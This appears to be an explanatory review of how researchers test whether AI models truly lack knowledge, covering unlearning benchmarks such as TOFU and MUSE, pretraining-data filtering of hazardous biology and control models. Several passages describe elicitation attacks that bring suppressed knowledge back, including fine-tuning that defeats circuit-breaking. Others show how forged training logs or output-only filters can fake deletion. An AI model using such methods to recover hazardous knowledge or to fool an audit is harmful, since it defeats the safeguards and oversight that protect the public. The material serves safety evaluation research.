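# Models That Never Saw the Data: Controls for Testing Whether Knowledge Is Absent

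## What a never-exposed model is and what it is compared with

A never-exposed model is an AI model whose training data, as far as its makers could ensure, did not contain some target material. Researchers use such models as controls when they test what other models know. Typically, an evaluator looks for hazardous knowledge, such as laboratory methods for modifying viruses, by questioning a language model or inspecting its internals. If the evaluator finds nothing, the knowledge may be absent or the search may have missed it. Outputs alone often can't settle which, because a model that hides an answer can give the same wrong answer as a model that never knew it, as Dingeto points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026). The evaluator can therefore run the same search on a never-exposed model and compare the results.

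### Where knowledge sits and how people look for it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of its development. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its processing nodes. Fine-tuning later changes the same weights in a much smaller round of training on a chosen dataset.

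The weights stay fixed while someone uses the finished model. The activations, which are the numbers the nodes produce as an input passes through the layers, change from one question to the next. Neither the weights nor the activations have a labelled slot for a fact about virology, so looking for it requires indirect methods.

One such tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher feeds the model a few hundred statements known to be true or false, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict from them whether each statement is true. The researcher then scores the probe on statements it has not seen. A high score suggests that the model represents the information somewhere, even if its answers don't show it. But some of the score may come from what the probe learned from its few hundred labelled examples.

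An elicitation attack tries to bring out the knowledge by prompting, by changing activations while the model runs, or by further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried all three on models they had pretrained without certain biology texts. They put 16 solved questions into the prompt, optimised disturbances of the activations at several layers, and fine-tuned on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had withheld. Correct answers after further training are hard to interpret, because the attack may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the model the material.

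### The same training run without F

Let D be all the data that went into a model, and let the forget set F be the part whose influence somebody wants gone. The rest of D is the retain set. The natural control is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set, with the same architecture and training recipe. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this comparison for single documents, measuring how a model's predictions change when training omits one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define successful deletion as likeness to the retrained model. They also treat the outcome of training as a random draw, because two runs on the same data do not end in the same weights. One retrained model is therefore a single sample of the models that training without F could produce, and a careful comparison needs several.

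F is a set of documents, and the knowledge in it may also appear in documents outside it. If F contains a journal article about a technique and a forum post in the retain set describes the same technique, the retrained model may still answer questions about it well. Yoon and colleagues accept this because they are asking whether the influence of F has gone. If the concern is the technique itself, F must include every copy and paraphrase of the information. Only then does retraining without F give a never-exposed model in the sense that matters for safety.

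People usually want the influence of F removed for legal or safety reasons. Privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their data, and authors have sued developers over the use of their books, as in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Developers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Retraining a large model is often impractical, so developers try to meet these demands by altering the finished model, which is called machine unlearning. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims: removing the influence of particular data, which is often crucial for intellectual property, and removing a capability, which it describes as more practical for safety. Removing a capability is the broader aim because it covers knowledge from any source. One project described in the paper aimed to stop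 a model from producing Harry Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. With either aim, the developer starts with an exposed model, which was trained on everything, and ends with an unlearned model that no longer shows the target knowledge. That knowledge may still be in the weights, and the obvious way to check is to compare the unlearned model with the retrained model.

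### Kinds of control

Ideally, a control would differ from the tested model only in never having been trained on the target material. The controls in use fall short of this in different ways.

| Control | What it holds constant | What differs or stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model (the original run repeated on D minus F) | Architecture, training recipe, all other data | Chance variation between runs; total amount of data, unless the makers fill the gap that F leaves; copies of the target outside F |
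| Filtered model (pretrained on data from which a classifier or word list removed a topic) | Architecture, recipe and most other data, provided its makers also train an exposed twin | Harmless text that the filter took out along with the target; target text that it let through |
| Model fine-tuned only on the retain set | The base model with its whole pretraining; the fine-tuning recipe | Anything the base model already knew about the target |
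| Model whose data stop at an earlier date | Sometimes the architecture and developer; for an earlier checkpoint of the same run, the training history up to that point | All later data, related to the target or not; length of training; older texts on the same subject |
| Unrelated model | The questions and the scoring | Architecture, size, general ability, and nearly all knowledge of what the training data contained |
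| Randomly initialised model (weights never trained) | Architecture; the way the researcher fits the probe | All learning, including ordinary language |

Differences in the amount of training data are easy to overlook. A model pretrained on less text may do worse on a hazardous topic because it is a slightly worse model overall. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same architecture and trained each on 550 billion tokens, repeating or substituting other documents to replace the ones they had removed. What a model misses also depends on the filter. Theirs dropped whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies a filter that works on individual tokens, so two filtered models can lack the same topic and still have been trained on rather different text.

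Fine-tuning only on the retain set takes much less compute than any of this, and it works cleanly when pretraining cannot have contained the target. To ensure that, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In the variant with the largest forget set, the exposed model trains on all 200 authors and the control trains on 180. Since the authors are fictional, anything the control knows about the missing 20 can only come from their resemblance to something else. The drawback is that the knowledge is artificial. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) observes that planting knowledge in order to remove it guarantees exposure but also changes what the model knew before. Facts planted in a short round of fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than facts a model saw many times in pretraining, so a test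 that works on planted facts could still fail on pretrained ones.

The bottom rows of the table suit narrower purposes. Yoon and colleagues allow a checkpoint from before the developer introduced F as one of the stand-ins, provided the researcher states what it does and does not approximate. A randomly initialised model can't represent a model that lacks only virology, because it has learned nothing, but it can expose a bad probe. If a probe does well on its activations, the probe must be picking up something in the wording of the statements.

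Researchers can also avoid using a second model by keeping the tested model and changing the questions. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) call a model trained from scratch without the concept the ideal ground truth, but judge it prohibitively expensive. They instead use questions about the invented TOFU authors as their example of real ignorance and questions about Harry Potter as their example of real knowledge. This has the important advantage of guaranteeing that the models do not know the answers about the invented authors. But the two sets of questions differ in more than whether the model knows the answers. For example, an invented name is a rare string of letters. With a never-exposed model, a researcher could ask both models the same questions.

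### Reading a score of 62%

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 statements about a hazardous topic, half of them true. A probe on the activations of an unlearned model classifies 62% of the statements correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so some knowledge appears to have survived the unlearning, enough to raise accuracy by 12 points.

The evaluator then fits the same kind of probe, with the same statements, to five never-exposed models. If they average 50%, give or take a point or two, leftover knowledge explains the gap between them and the unlearned model's 62% better than chance does, because the standard error of a single score on 1,000 statements is only about 1.5 points. If they instead average 61% and range from 58% to 64%, the unlearned model's score is typical of models that never saw the data, so it is no evidence that any knowledge survived.

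The false-positive floor of a test for knowledge is the score that never-exposed models get on it. The floor has to be measured because it can differ from the chance level, which follows from the format of the questions. In both versions of the story the chance level is 50%, but the floor is 50% in one and 61% in the other.

A floor is not enough to read the score, because the test might be too weak to detect the knowledge in any model. The evaluator also needs the exposed model. If that scores 85%, the tested model's place between floor and ceiling is

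(tested score − floor) / (exposed score − floor),

which comes to 12/35, or about 34%, with the floor at 50%, and to 1/24, or about 4%, with the floor at 61%. If the exposed model scored only 63% against a floor of 61%, the test could hardly tell knowledge from ignorance at all, and a low score on the unlearned model would reassure nobody. Some existing metrics already build the floor in. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes several that take a raw score for guessing whether a text was in the training data and scale it against the score of a model trained only on the retain set.

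A model that never saw the data can still score well above chance. Maini and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE, here the share of the reference answer's words that a model's answer reproduces in the same order. The language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 before it had seen anything about the invented authors and 0.985 after fine-tuning on them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) explains that a ROUGE score can rise without knowledge of the target fact when an answer matches unrelated parts of the reference. A reply that repeats the question's wording will often do this.

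A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without the knowledge being tested. On a widely used four-option test of hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Dingeto, whose method uses a model's activations to identify which of several answers it recognises as correct, reports scores of 0.28 to 0.40 on questions outside the models' knowledge, where chance is also 0.25. These scores are clearly above chance, but they come from changing the questions, so a never-exposed model might score differently.

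### Absence, suppression, residual exposure and reconstruction

Never-exposed models might score 61% because the test is flawed, for example if its true statements tend to be longer, or because the models have some relevant knowledge. Distinguishing between these explanations requires four terms. One imaginary case can illustrate them all, a dangerous laboratory protocol for which F contains every known paper.

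Knowledge of the protocol is absent if it is not in the weights and the model cannot work it out from what it does know. It is suppressed if the weights still store it but something, such as training the model to refuse or give nonsense answers on the subject, keeps it out of the outputs. Knowledge can be suppressed only in a model that was exposed to it, so suppression is a persistent concern with unlearned models. A telltale sign of suppression is that the knowledge returns after training that could not have taught it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after pretraining quickly became ineffective when they fine-tuned the model on general text unrelated to biology.

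The remaining terms apply to the controls themselves. Residual exposure is target material that filtering missed, such as a Portuguese review article that an English word list did not catch. Reconstruction is when a model arrives at the protocol by inference or transfer from data that was deliberately kept, such as textbook chemistry and papers on harmless relatives of the organism.

How to interpret the unlearned model's 62% depends on what produced the floor of 61%. If a flaw in the test produced it, the model's result fits absence. If residual exposure produced it, the controls are contaminated and the true floor may be nearer 50%, in which case the evaluator is about to clear a model that still holds a good part of the protocol. If reconstruction produced it, the comparison is sound and the unlearning may well have removed everything that F contributed, but both kinds of model can still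 supply part of a dangerous protocol. That remaining ability doesn't matter to a regulator checking a deletion request, but it does to somebody deciding whether to publish the weights. All three explanations fit the same two scores, so the evaluator has to distinguish them by other means, such as searching the retain set for missed documents or rewriting the statements to remove cues.

Image generators provide a real example of the puzzle. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports on models trained on a pool of pictures with 0% unsafe content, one of which still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that "0%" depends on the labeller that sorted the pool, which is the residual-exposure objection, but argues that missed images do not explain this baseline rate. It also tests whether synthetic training pictures were the cause, but using real ones raised the rate to 23.1%. The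 model may have reconstructed unsafe content from innocuous pictures, though mistakes in scoring the outputs could look much the same. Fine-tuning the 16.6% model on only safe images raised its rate to 25.3%, a larger rise than in the models whose training pools had contained unsafe pictures. Without a control, an evaluator who saw that rise in an unlearned model might easily have mistaken it for suppressed knowledge coming back.

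## The case for judging absence by likeness to a retrained model

One long-standing view judges whether a model has lost the forget set F solely by comparing it with a model retrained without F. The model passes if nobody can tell the two apart, so it can fail by answering questions about F worse than the retrained model as well as by answering them better. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, call this comparison the gold standard but concede that it is typically infeasible for large language models.

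### From deletion requests to a definition

Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015 as a way to remove a data point's effect from a trained model. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues proposed a definition of data deletion with European privacy law in mind. In 2020, Guo and colleagues published certified removal, a method with a mathematical guarantee about the resulting model. Yoon and colleagues cite the 2019 and 2020 papers for what they call the classical formulation, which requires an unlearned model to be at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data.

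Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) kept retraining but reduced the computation it requires. Their scheme splits the data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate network on each, and combines the networks' predictions. A deletion request then affects one shard, so with 20 equal shards the developer repeats about a twentieth of the training. None of the 20 networks in the new ensemble has ever processed the deleted record, so the developer can establish its absence without testing the ensemble's knowledge. But Thaker and colleagues judge this scheme and the other provable methods largely inapplicable to language models, because of their size and running time.

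Later work on language models kept the word "unlearning" but often dropped the comparison with a retrained model. In a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for deletion that researchers judge against such a model. They note that it is now also used for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the activations, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. They object to the shared name rather than the techniques, because readers can't tell which guarantee a paper is offering.

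They also argue that F defines what the model should forget. Somebody has to decide whether an instruction to forget Stephen King covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations, but no such decision is needed if F is a list of documents. The model must then lose whatever it learned from F, including any transferable skill, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each term commits its user to a particular kind of evidence.

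### Exact and approximate unlearning

Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions of models. Let R be the model that comes out of retraining without F, and U the model that comes out of the unlearning method, both of them random. Exact unlearning requires

𝓛(U) = 𝓛(R)

where 𝓛 stands for the probability distribution over possible models. U need not equal any particular retrained model. It has to be as likely to turn out in any given way as a retrained model is, and this must hold whatever the training data and whatever part of them F is.

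Hardly anyone can meet that standard at scale, so most researchers relax it. They choose a measure of distance between the two distributions and a tolerance. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Both inequalities must hold for every set of models S, such as the set of all models that answer some question about F correctly. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit on the ratio alone would be too strict. When both are zero, the definition is exact again.

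Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20% of retrained models answer the question correctly. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first inequality allows at most 23.1% of unlearned models to answer it correctly, and the second requires at least 17.2% to. A method that produces only models that refuse to answer would therefore violate the definition.

The distance can be between the models' weights or between their behaviours on chosen prompts. Yoon and colleagues regard several choices as reasonable, as long as the baseline is a model retrained without F. The result can depend on the choice, because two models may behave alike on one set of prompts and quite differently on another, or behave alike on every prompt but differ internally.

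### How TOFU tests for likeness

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to make it practical to compare an unlearned language model with a retrained one. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

When Maini and colleagues let GPT-4 invent 50 authors freely, most were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in 1975, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could have guessed a good deal about such authors from its pretraining. For the final 200 authors, the researchers therefore specified details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' occupations in the prompt, and took words for the titles from a catalogue of real books.

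The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Researchers apply an unlearning method to the exposed model and compare the result with the control, which was fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question about the missing authors. One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, which they reword, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. They also prepare five wrong answers in the same form, such as romance. Then

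truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the reworded right answer)

Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so each probability is first raised to the power 1/(number of tokens). A ten-token answer with a total probability of 0.107, for example, counts as 0.8, since 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.107. With invented numbers, the Montenegro question might come out like this:

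| Model | Right answer, reworded | Wrong answers, average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Retrained | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Unlearned, some knowledge left | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Unlearned, pushed too far | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

The third model gives the right answer a lower probability than the retrained model does, so a check of that probability alone would pass it. But the ratio shows that it still gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones. The model in the last row avoids the right answer, which ignorance alone would not explain.

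With 20 missing authors and 20 questions about each, every model yields 400 truth ratios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' ratios by finding the value at which the share of ratios at or below it differs most between the models. It then converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality. A high forget quality means that the test detected no difference between the models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike.

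How much weaker depends on the number of questions. By the formula Maini and colleagues give, a gap of about 10 percentage points is enough to fail a model at the usual 0.05 threshold when each collection has 400 ratios. When only two authors are missing, there are 40 ratios per model and the gap has to exceed 30 points, so the test can miss a fairly large difference.

The researchers also ran the test on models whose history they knew. It separated the exposed Llama-2-7B from the control that lacked 20 authors, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. It did not separate controls that lacked different numbers of authors from one another (p-values between 0.77 and 0.99). At the 0.05 threshold, however, it also separated the original base model, which had never seen any of the authors, from the control that lacked 20 authors (p = 0.0031) and the one that lacked 10 (p = 0.0297). Maini and colleagues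 describe the base model as indistinguishable from the controls, but at that threshold this is true only for the control that lacked two authors (p = 0.165).

So failing the test doesn't prove that a model knows anything about the missing authors, because a model with no knowledge of them can fail too. The base model probably fails because it never learned what answers of this kind sound like, which the control learned from fine-tuning on 180 other invented authors. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles one with a particular training history, and not having seen the missing authors is only part of that history.

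None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author forget set, even when they doubled the length of unlearning. When the forget set had ten authors, some models did score well, but their other abilities declined severely. Several began to produce gibberish. When asked about an author's plans, one produced "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". A broken model like this can score well because it may find right and wrong answers equally improbable, much as a model that never learned the facts does. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality together with a score for general usefulness. This score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts, so a very low result on any one of them lowers it sharply.

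*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set. Its method uses differences between logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. Yoon and colleagues classify logit differencing during generation as an external filter that leaves the underlying weights unchanged. If they are right, a system can pass TOFU's test almost perfectly while still containing the unchanged model that saw the data, because the test compares only outputs.

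### Why a lower score is not a better one

Many evaluations skip the retrained control and count any fall in correct answers as progress. Yoon and colleagues complain that some later papers use even TOFU this way. But a retrained model still gets some answers partly right, as Llama-2-7B did when it scored 0.364 on word overlap before seeing any of the invented authors. Someone who knows only that a woman writes novels can guess that she has won a literary prize, and will sometimes be right. If an unlearned model scores 0.05 where the retrained one scores 0.36, unlearning has probably pushed it away from answers that a model without the knowledge would give, which is a sign of suppression. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* also found older methods scoring well below the retrained model, but because most of their answers were nonsense.

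A retrained model may also make up a plausible answer because it never saw the evidence, which was in the forget set, F. Yoon and colleagues accept this, just as they accept correct answers drawn from the retain set. They argue that a developer who wants the model to abstain in such cases is asking for a particular policy and should evaluate it as one.

A single benchmark can use both ways of scoring. MUSE, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, includes a retrained model. According to Yoon and colleagues, MUSE uses that model as the standard for privacy leakage, but simply treats lower word overlap as better when measuring how much text or knowledge a model has memorised.

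MUSE measures privacy leakage with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Models often assign higher probabilities to texts they have trained on. The benchmark scores the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the attack scores 0.5 on the retrained model, a score of 0.7 on an unlearned model means that its probabilities for the forget set are still too high. A score of 0.2 also reveals membership, because those probabilities are abnormally low and the attacker can reverse the guess. The target should be the retrained model's score, which may not be exactly 0.5 if the forget set differs from the unseen texts in style or date.

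### Comparing what happens inside

An unlearned model's outputs can match a retrained model's even when its internals do not. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) showed this with image classifiers in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*. They trained a network on about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, then retrained it from scratch without 100 randomly chosen classes. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the original network.

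One of the methods, pseudo-labelling, trains the model to give each picture in the forget set the most likely label among the remaining classes. Judged by the model's answers, it worked very well. The model's accuracy differed from the retrained model's by an average of 1.6 percentage points across pictures from removed and remaining classes. A membership-inference attack classified 99% of the forget set as unseen, compared with 100% for the retrained model.

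Kim and colleagues compared the models' internals using centred kernel alignment. This method records how similar a model's activations are for every pair of pictures in a set, then measures how closely those similarities match between two models. All nine unlearned models were closer to the original than to the retrained model. On one separate collection of pictures, the original model's similarity to the retrained model was 89.8%. Pseudo-labelling raised this to 91.6%. Only one other method improved on the original, and the other seven made the model less like the retrained one. The same two methods were the only ones to improve on the original in the other two collections.

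Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods mainly change the network's last layer, which is enough to alter its answers, and leave the earlier layers, which do most of the recognition, largely as they were. They also made the test harder by removing the classes most similar to the pictures used for the comparison. When classes are removed at random, similar ones remain, and the network learns much the same features from them. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores of the two best methods held up but their internal scores fell.

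This is good evidence that models with matching answers can differ internally, but weaker evidence that the unlearned model retains knowledge. The unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the retrained model starts from scratch, so some of the unlearned model's similarity to the original comes from its starting point. The retrained model scores 100% because it is compared with itself. A second model retrained from a different random start would probably score lower, and its score would be a fairer target.

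### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that deletion can't be proved from a model's weights. At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer who has promised to delete a record could therefore forge the training log by replacing every batch that contained the record with another that produces almost the same step. The log would then describe a training run that never used the record but ended in the weights the developer already has.

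Thudi and colleagues proved that forging becomes easier as batches grow, because the averages of large batches cluster around the same value. They also tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For steps that had used a chosen image, they drew many alternative batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose step ended nearest the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about one millionth. Even when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data, it stayed below one ten-thousandth. They present these as initial results. Each test covered a single step starting from the recorded weights, and the network was tiny by current standards. But whatever the network's size, if the same weights can arise with or without a record, the weights alone can't show whether training used it.

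Defenders of the retrained standard can reply that exact unlearning has always compared the distributions of models that two procedures produce, not single sets of weights. Two different procedures can produce the same weights, just as a fair die and a loaded one can both show a four, but differ in how often they do.

Thudi and colleagues anticipate this, arguing that a forger could also match the whole distribution of models by adjusting how often training picks each batch. That works only if the forger may change the training procedure, but the definition fixes it as ordinary training on the retain set, with batches drawn in the ordinary way. A forger selects batches for their resemblance to steps that used the deleted record, so the selection depends on that record. Thudi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, arguing that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms and that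 researchers have to constrain the training process to rule out such tricks.

The definition still holds, but an outsider can't verify that a model meets it by inspecting the finished model. This hardly matters to an evaluator who trains the control personally, because nobody is trying to cheat. But a regulator who depends on the developer's account needs evidence about the computation and where its data came from. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited. It proposes testing for statistical independence instead, and proves that independence, combined with a usefulness requirement, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

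### What a distribution costs

Two retrained models that differ only in their random seed can assign different probabilities to the same answer, which is one reason Maini and colleagues prefer the truth ratio to raw probabilities. Under the distributional definition, this variation is harmless in principle because the unlearned model only has to resemble a typical retrained model, though someone still has to find out what is typical.

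The earlier example allowed between 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models to answer a question correctly, against 20% of retrained ones. With five retrained models, the standard error on that 20% is about 18 percentage points, so the check is useless. With 500 it is still 1.8 points, barely small enough to check against the permitted range, and the evaluator needs a similar number of unlearned models too. The guidelines for a machine-unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 called for more than 500 copies of the model. Maini and colleagues ruled that out for language models. Even for the image classifier of Kim and colleagues, one retraining took 4,667 minutes (just over three days), so 500 in succession would take more than four years.

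TOFU avoids training many models by using many questions. Its 400 truth ratios come from one unlearned model and one control, and the test shows whether the two models differ across the questions as a whole. The test ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so two models that know about different authors could appear alike. It also can't show how much a second control would have differed from the first. An evaluator with enough compute for a few more fine-tuning runs can measure that directly by testing the controls against one another before testing the unlearned model against any of them.

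## The case that filtering pretraining data produces real ignorance

Matching a never-exposed model is evidence of ignorance only if the never-exposed model is itself ignorant. This needs testing, because facts recur across the web and no filter catches every copy. The strongest evidence that filtering works comes from two studies from August 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues withheld text about weapons-related biology and then tried hard to restore the missing knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic withheld text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and measured how much less their models knew.

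### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues evaluated their models on WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what somebody would need to build a biological weapon. The test was released with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which served as examples of what to remove.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a word list, which O'Brien and colleagues made by using the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly" but also "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. Any other document goes on to ModernBERT, a small classifier that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimates how likely the text is to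 contain target material, taking long documents in chunks, and the filter drops a document if any chunk scores above about 1%.

For their two main filtered models, the researchers used a deliberately blunt filter during pretraining, the word list alone, which dropped 8.42% of the documents. On test documents that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the target material, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

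The two models differ in the final phase of training, which covers 50 billion tokens and has a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer text. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers applied the word list again and removed 9.36% of the documents. For the "weak filter" model, they added the classifier, which cleared many of the flagged documents, and removed only 4.96%.

The researchers trained every model for 550 billion tokens. In pretraining, they went through the documents that remained after filtering slightly more than once. In the final phase with the weak filter, they replaced the removed documents with ones that contained listed terms but the classifier had judged harmless, which kept the share of scientific text similar.

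Filtering required little extra computation. For another model, the researchers ran both filtering stages on all the data, which took 0.83% as much computation as training. The weak filter took 0.61% because it needed the classifier only in the final phase.

### Scores near chance

O'Brien and colleagues scored the models on two versions of the hazard test. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all four options together. In the cloze version, the researchers compute the probability of each answer separately, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice, so the model never sees the options together. Guessing gives 25% on both versions.

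| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, pretraining | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final phase | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard questions, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Hazard questions, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

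The cloze version has 1,076 questions, so the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.3 percentage points. Both filtered models therefore score close to chance. On multiple choice they still score 9 or 10 points above chance, even though the researchers left out 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some of that margin may still come from such shortcuts.

The general scores support the claim that the filter removed little else, though more strongly for the weak filter than for the strong one, which lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, so it doesn't mean that filtering improved the model. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained the models further on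 exam questions.

The researchers tested whether the filtered models did badly because they were unused to the exam format, since the word list might have removed many exam-style documents. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after screening those documents with the word list. Both models gained about two points on the hazard questions, so the gap between them remained about ten points.

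Luck in a single training run is also unlikely to explain the result. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four ways of combining the word list and the two-stage filter across the two phases of training, and every combination scored between 24.4% and 26.8% on cloze. However, they report only one run of each recipe, so we don't know how much scores would vary if the same recipe were repeated.

### The contrast with circuit-breaking

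For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues suppressed the unfiltered model's knowledge of hazardous biology with a technique called circuit-breaking, which trains small additions to the weights at several layers. The additions barely change the activations for ordinary text. For text about hazardous biology, they turn the activations in a direction unrelated to the original, so that later layers can no longer use them. The resulting model has trained on every document that was withheld from the filtered models.

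The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze questions. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice results would have concluded that the circuit-broken model had the least knowledge, even though it was trained on all the data.

The researchers then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not focused on biology. Circuit-breaking soon stopped working, and the hazard scores of the circuit-broken models rose again. The filtered models' scores did not change.

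The main argument for real absence is that a model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it, whereas almost any further training may disturb whatever keeps stored knowledge out of a model's outputs. As this predicts, the two kinds of model reacted differently to training on text that teaches nothing about the subject.

The circuit-broken model must have already known the answers, rather than learned them from the Wikipedia articles about biology. The filtered models trained on the same articles and gained nothing that the test could detect.

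O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on the kind of text they had withheld, using the papers that came with the benchmark for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. This test favored an attacker because the benchmark's questions come from the same body of papers. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. Most earlier safeguards had also failed within a few hundred steps.

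The filtered models also improved, but they still performed noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end. "Resistant" here means only that this gap remained. O'Brien and colleagues do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

Some of this improvement may not reflect knowledge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used a language model to rewrite the papers with false content and mixed the results into the training data, hoping to lower the scores further. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that any text about biology, even if it is false, helps a model guess better on this test.

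The group released 18 models with the same architecture, including the unfiltered model, five filtered ones, checkpoints from before the final phase, and several versions with circuit-breaking. The lightest filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Evaluators can try a new test for hidden knowledge on an exposed model, a filtered model and a suppressed model without pretraining any of them. This saves considerable money, since the project's pretraining ran under a computing contract worth $476,000.

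### What slow relearning can and cannot prove

O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks the machinery for the harmful behaviour. But a model may also relearn slowly because something is hindering its learning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives an example of such hindrance. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained language models of up to one billion parameters on web text from which they had removed the most medical fifth. For some of the models, they interrupted training every 50 steps with an update that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. They then trained all the models on medical research articles and counted how many tokens each needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the filtered model trained without interruptions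 needed about 0.10 million tokens, and the one trained with them needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

A model that had processed medical documents relearned medicine far more slowly than one that had not. Whether it stored anything from those documents is unclear, but ignorance alone can't explain why it was slower than an ignorant model. If the goal is to resemble a retrained model, it was too slow to relearn. Relearning speed therefore needs its own control, and the WikiText result is better evidence that the knowledge is absent than the 305 million tokens are.

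The 0.10 million token figure also appears to weaken the case for filtering, because it is about 3,000 times smaller than the amount of training that O'Brien's models resisted. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of medical articles, which improves as soon as the model learns their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The unfiltered model that set the target in *DETER* had also received no extra training on research articles, so the filtered model could make up for missing medical knowledge by learning the genre better.

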